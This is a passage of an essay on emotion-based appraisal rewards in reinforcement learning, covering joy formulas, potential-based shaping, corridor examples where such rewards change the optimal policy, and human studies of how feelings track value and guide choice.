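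Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, build the fading into their formula for joy:

J = [r + V(s′) − V(s)] × (1 − P)

P is the probability that the agent's action would lead to the new state. If a step raises the value by 0.1 and brings no immediate reward, joy is 0.08 when the new state had a probability of 0.2, but 0.02 when it had a probability of 0.8. In the corridor, moves always succeed, so joy is zero for an agent with the correct probabilities, even when it enters the goal.

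A feeling that fades as the agent masters a task works well as a bonus on top of a task reward, because the agent eventually has only the task reward to pursue. But if the feeling is the only reward, the rewards for a mastered task shrink toward zero, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the behaviour it has just learned.

Whether a feeling fades also depends on whether the agent's predictions improve. The Soar agent in the 2009 maze almost always predicts an open path, so the same wall would surprise it on every visit. During a subtask, the agent assigns its predictions only a moderate outcome probability. If that probability is exactly 0.5, the surprise factor is 0.5 whatever the agent finds, and experience can't reduce it.

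### Can an appraisal reward change the best policy?

An agent that learned to maximize the steady feelings of a subtask could get stuck in it. Suppose the agent steps north and south beside the wall without going round it. Each step takes it back to the cell it has just left, so suddenness is 0 and the other values in the example average 1.7/7, or about 0.24. With a surprise factor of 0.5, each step earns a reward of about 0.12. If the subtask stays good and the discount factor is 0.99, stepping back and forth forever earns a discounted return of about 12.

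Walking to the goal takes six moves. Intensity can't exceed 1, so the feelings on those moves plus a task reward of 1 at the end can total at most 7. The best policy is now to stay beside the wall. Marinier and Laird's learning agents evidently avoided such a trap in their maze, since they learned faster than the standard learner, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

An appraisal reward can change the best policy for the task because of how the agent receives the feeling, not because the feeling depends on history. A designer could instead use the current feeling as a potential, Ψ, and add γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the task reward. Even if Ψ depends on mood and past detours, the best policy stays the same if Ψ meets the same conditions as any other changing potential.

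Making appraisal rewards potential-based would remove part of their benefit. For agents with limited perception, like Sequeira's foragers, a novelty bonus can partly replace memory. A potential-based bonus could speed up learning but could no longer make one policy better than another.

So the objection is strongest for an agent that can perceive what it needs and has a task reward its designer trusts. A forager that can't remember where it has been may find more food with a reward that changes its best policy. Appraisals also provide frequent feedback, which helps when food is rare. This is a weaker argument for them in a maze, where the change in distance to the goal also provides feedback on every move. The argument is stronger where nobody can measure progress, because novelty doesn't depend on the distance to a goal.

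### Is a good feeling a reward?

Besides speeding up learning, emotion models can help a robot communicate its state to people, as Moerland and colleagues point out. Broekens considers a model useful for this even if the emotion does not affect the robot's behaviour. But the claim that emotion explains motivation in people, as it does in the agents of Marinier's thesis, requires evidence that people's feelings act as rewards.

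In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), people chose repeatedly between pairs of images that won or lost them money, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Their ratings depended on the amount they won or lost, how it compared with what they had expected, and how it compared with what the other image would have paid.

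The importance of each influence varied between experiments. When people rated their general feelings, the comparison with expectations accounted for about half of the measured effects and the money for 18%. When people in another experiment rated how the image or its outcome made them feel, the money accounted for 71% and the comparison with expectations for 4%. The payments also differed between the two experiments, but the researchers had predicted that the more specific question would draw attention to the money.

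They then ran a third experiment, with 421 people, to separate the effects of feelings and money. A box on the screen showed a possible win or loss of up to $2. Half the time people received that amount whichever image they chose. Otherwise they received the outcome of their chosen image, a win or loss of at most five cents. Winning five cents feels worse when you could have won $2, so the box could change how people felt about an image without changing what the image was worth.

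People were less likely to choose an image again if the box had shown a larger amount when the image's outcome appeared. The effect was small but clear. The amount shown was irrelevant to the image's worth but still influenced choices, much as a badly designed bonus influences an artificial agent. This did no harm here because all the images had the same odds, but with unequal odds it could lead someone to avoid the better image.

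Perhaps people judged each outcome against the box, and this judgment influenced both their feelings and their choices. Parr and colleagues reply that a judgment that determines a feeling is itself part of the emotional response, which settles the question largely by definition. The part of the ratings that their model couldn't explain is better evidence. It was unrelated to the images' payouts, but people still tended to return to images that had felt better than the model predicted.

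In the dissertation *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr (2026) asks what the pleasantness of a feeling represents. Classical conditioning, in which people learn that a cue predicts an outcome without making choices, can show whether pleasantness reflects the cue's value or the learning update. Once a cue reliably predicts something good, its value is high but there is little left to learn from it. Pleasantness should therefore last if it reflects value and fade if it reflects the learning update.

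Parr reports initial evidence that how good or bad people feel tracks value, measured relative to a point of comparison, rather than the power to reinforce behaviour. An earlier account of this work, *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning*, found the same in three studies. It also found that more optimistic expectations can make people feel better about what they get. If feelings measured only how far an outcome exceeded expectations, higher expectations would make people feel worse. These findings count against models that equate joy with the learning update alone, although comparisons with expectations did matter in the choice experiments.

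If pleasantness tracks value, rewarding an artificial agent for feeling good would be a mistake. Value already includes the rewards the agent expects later, so rewarding it for value at every step counts the same future reward repeatedly. In the corridor, cell 3 has a value of 1. An agent that received this value as a reward on every step could stay there forever and collect a return of 10, far more than the task reward for entering the goal.

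The same feeling would make an excellent potential Φ, because the ideal potential is the optimal value function, but the designer would have to keep the task reward separate from it. People seem to mix the two. In Parr's account, a feeling represents value and also guides choices alongside external rewards, so an option that feels good can attract a person more than its external reward alone would.
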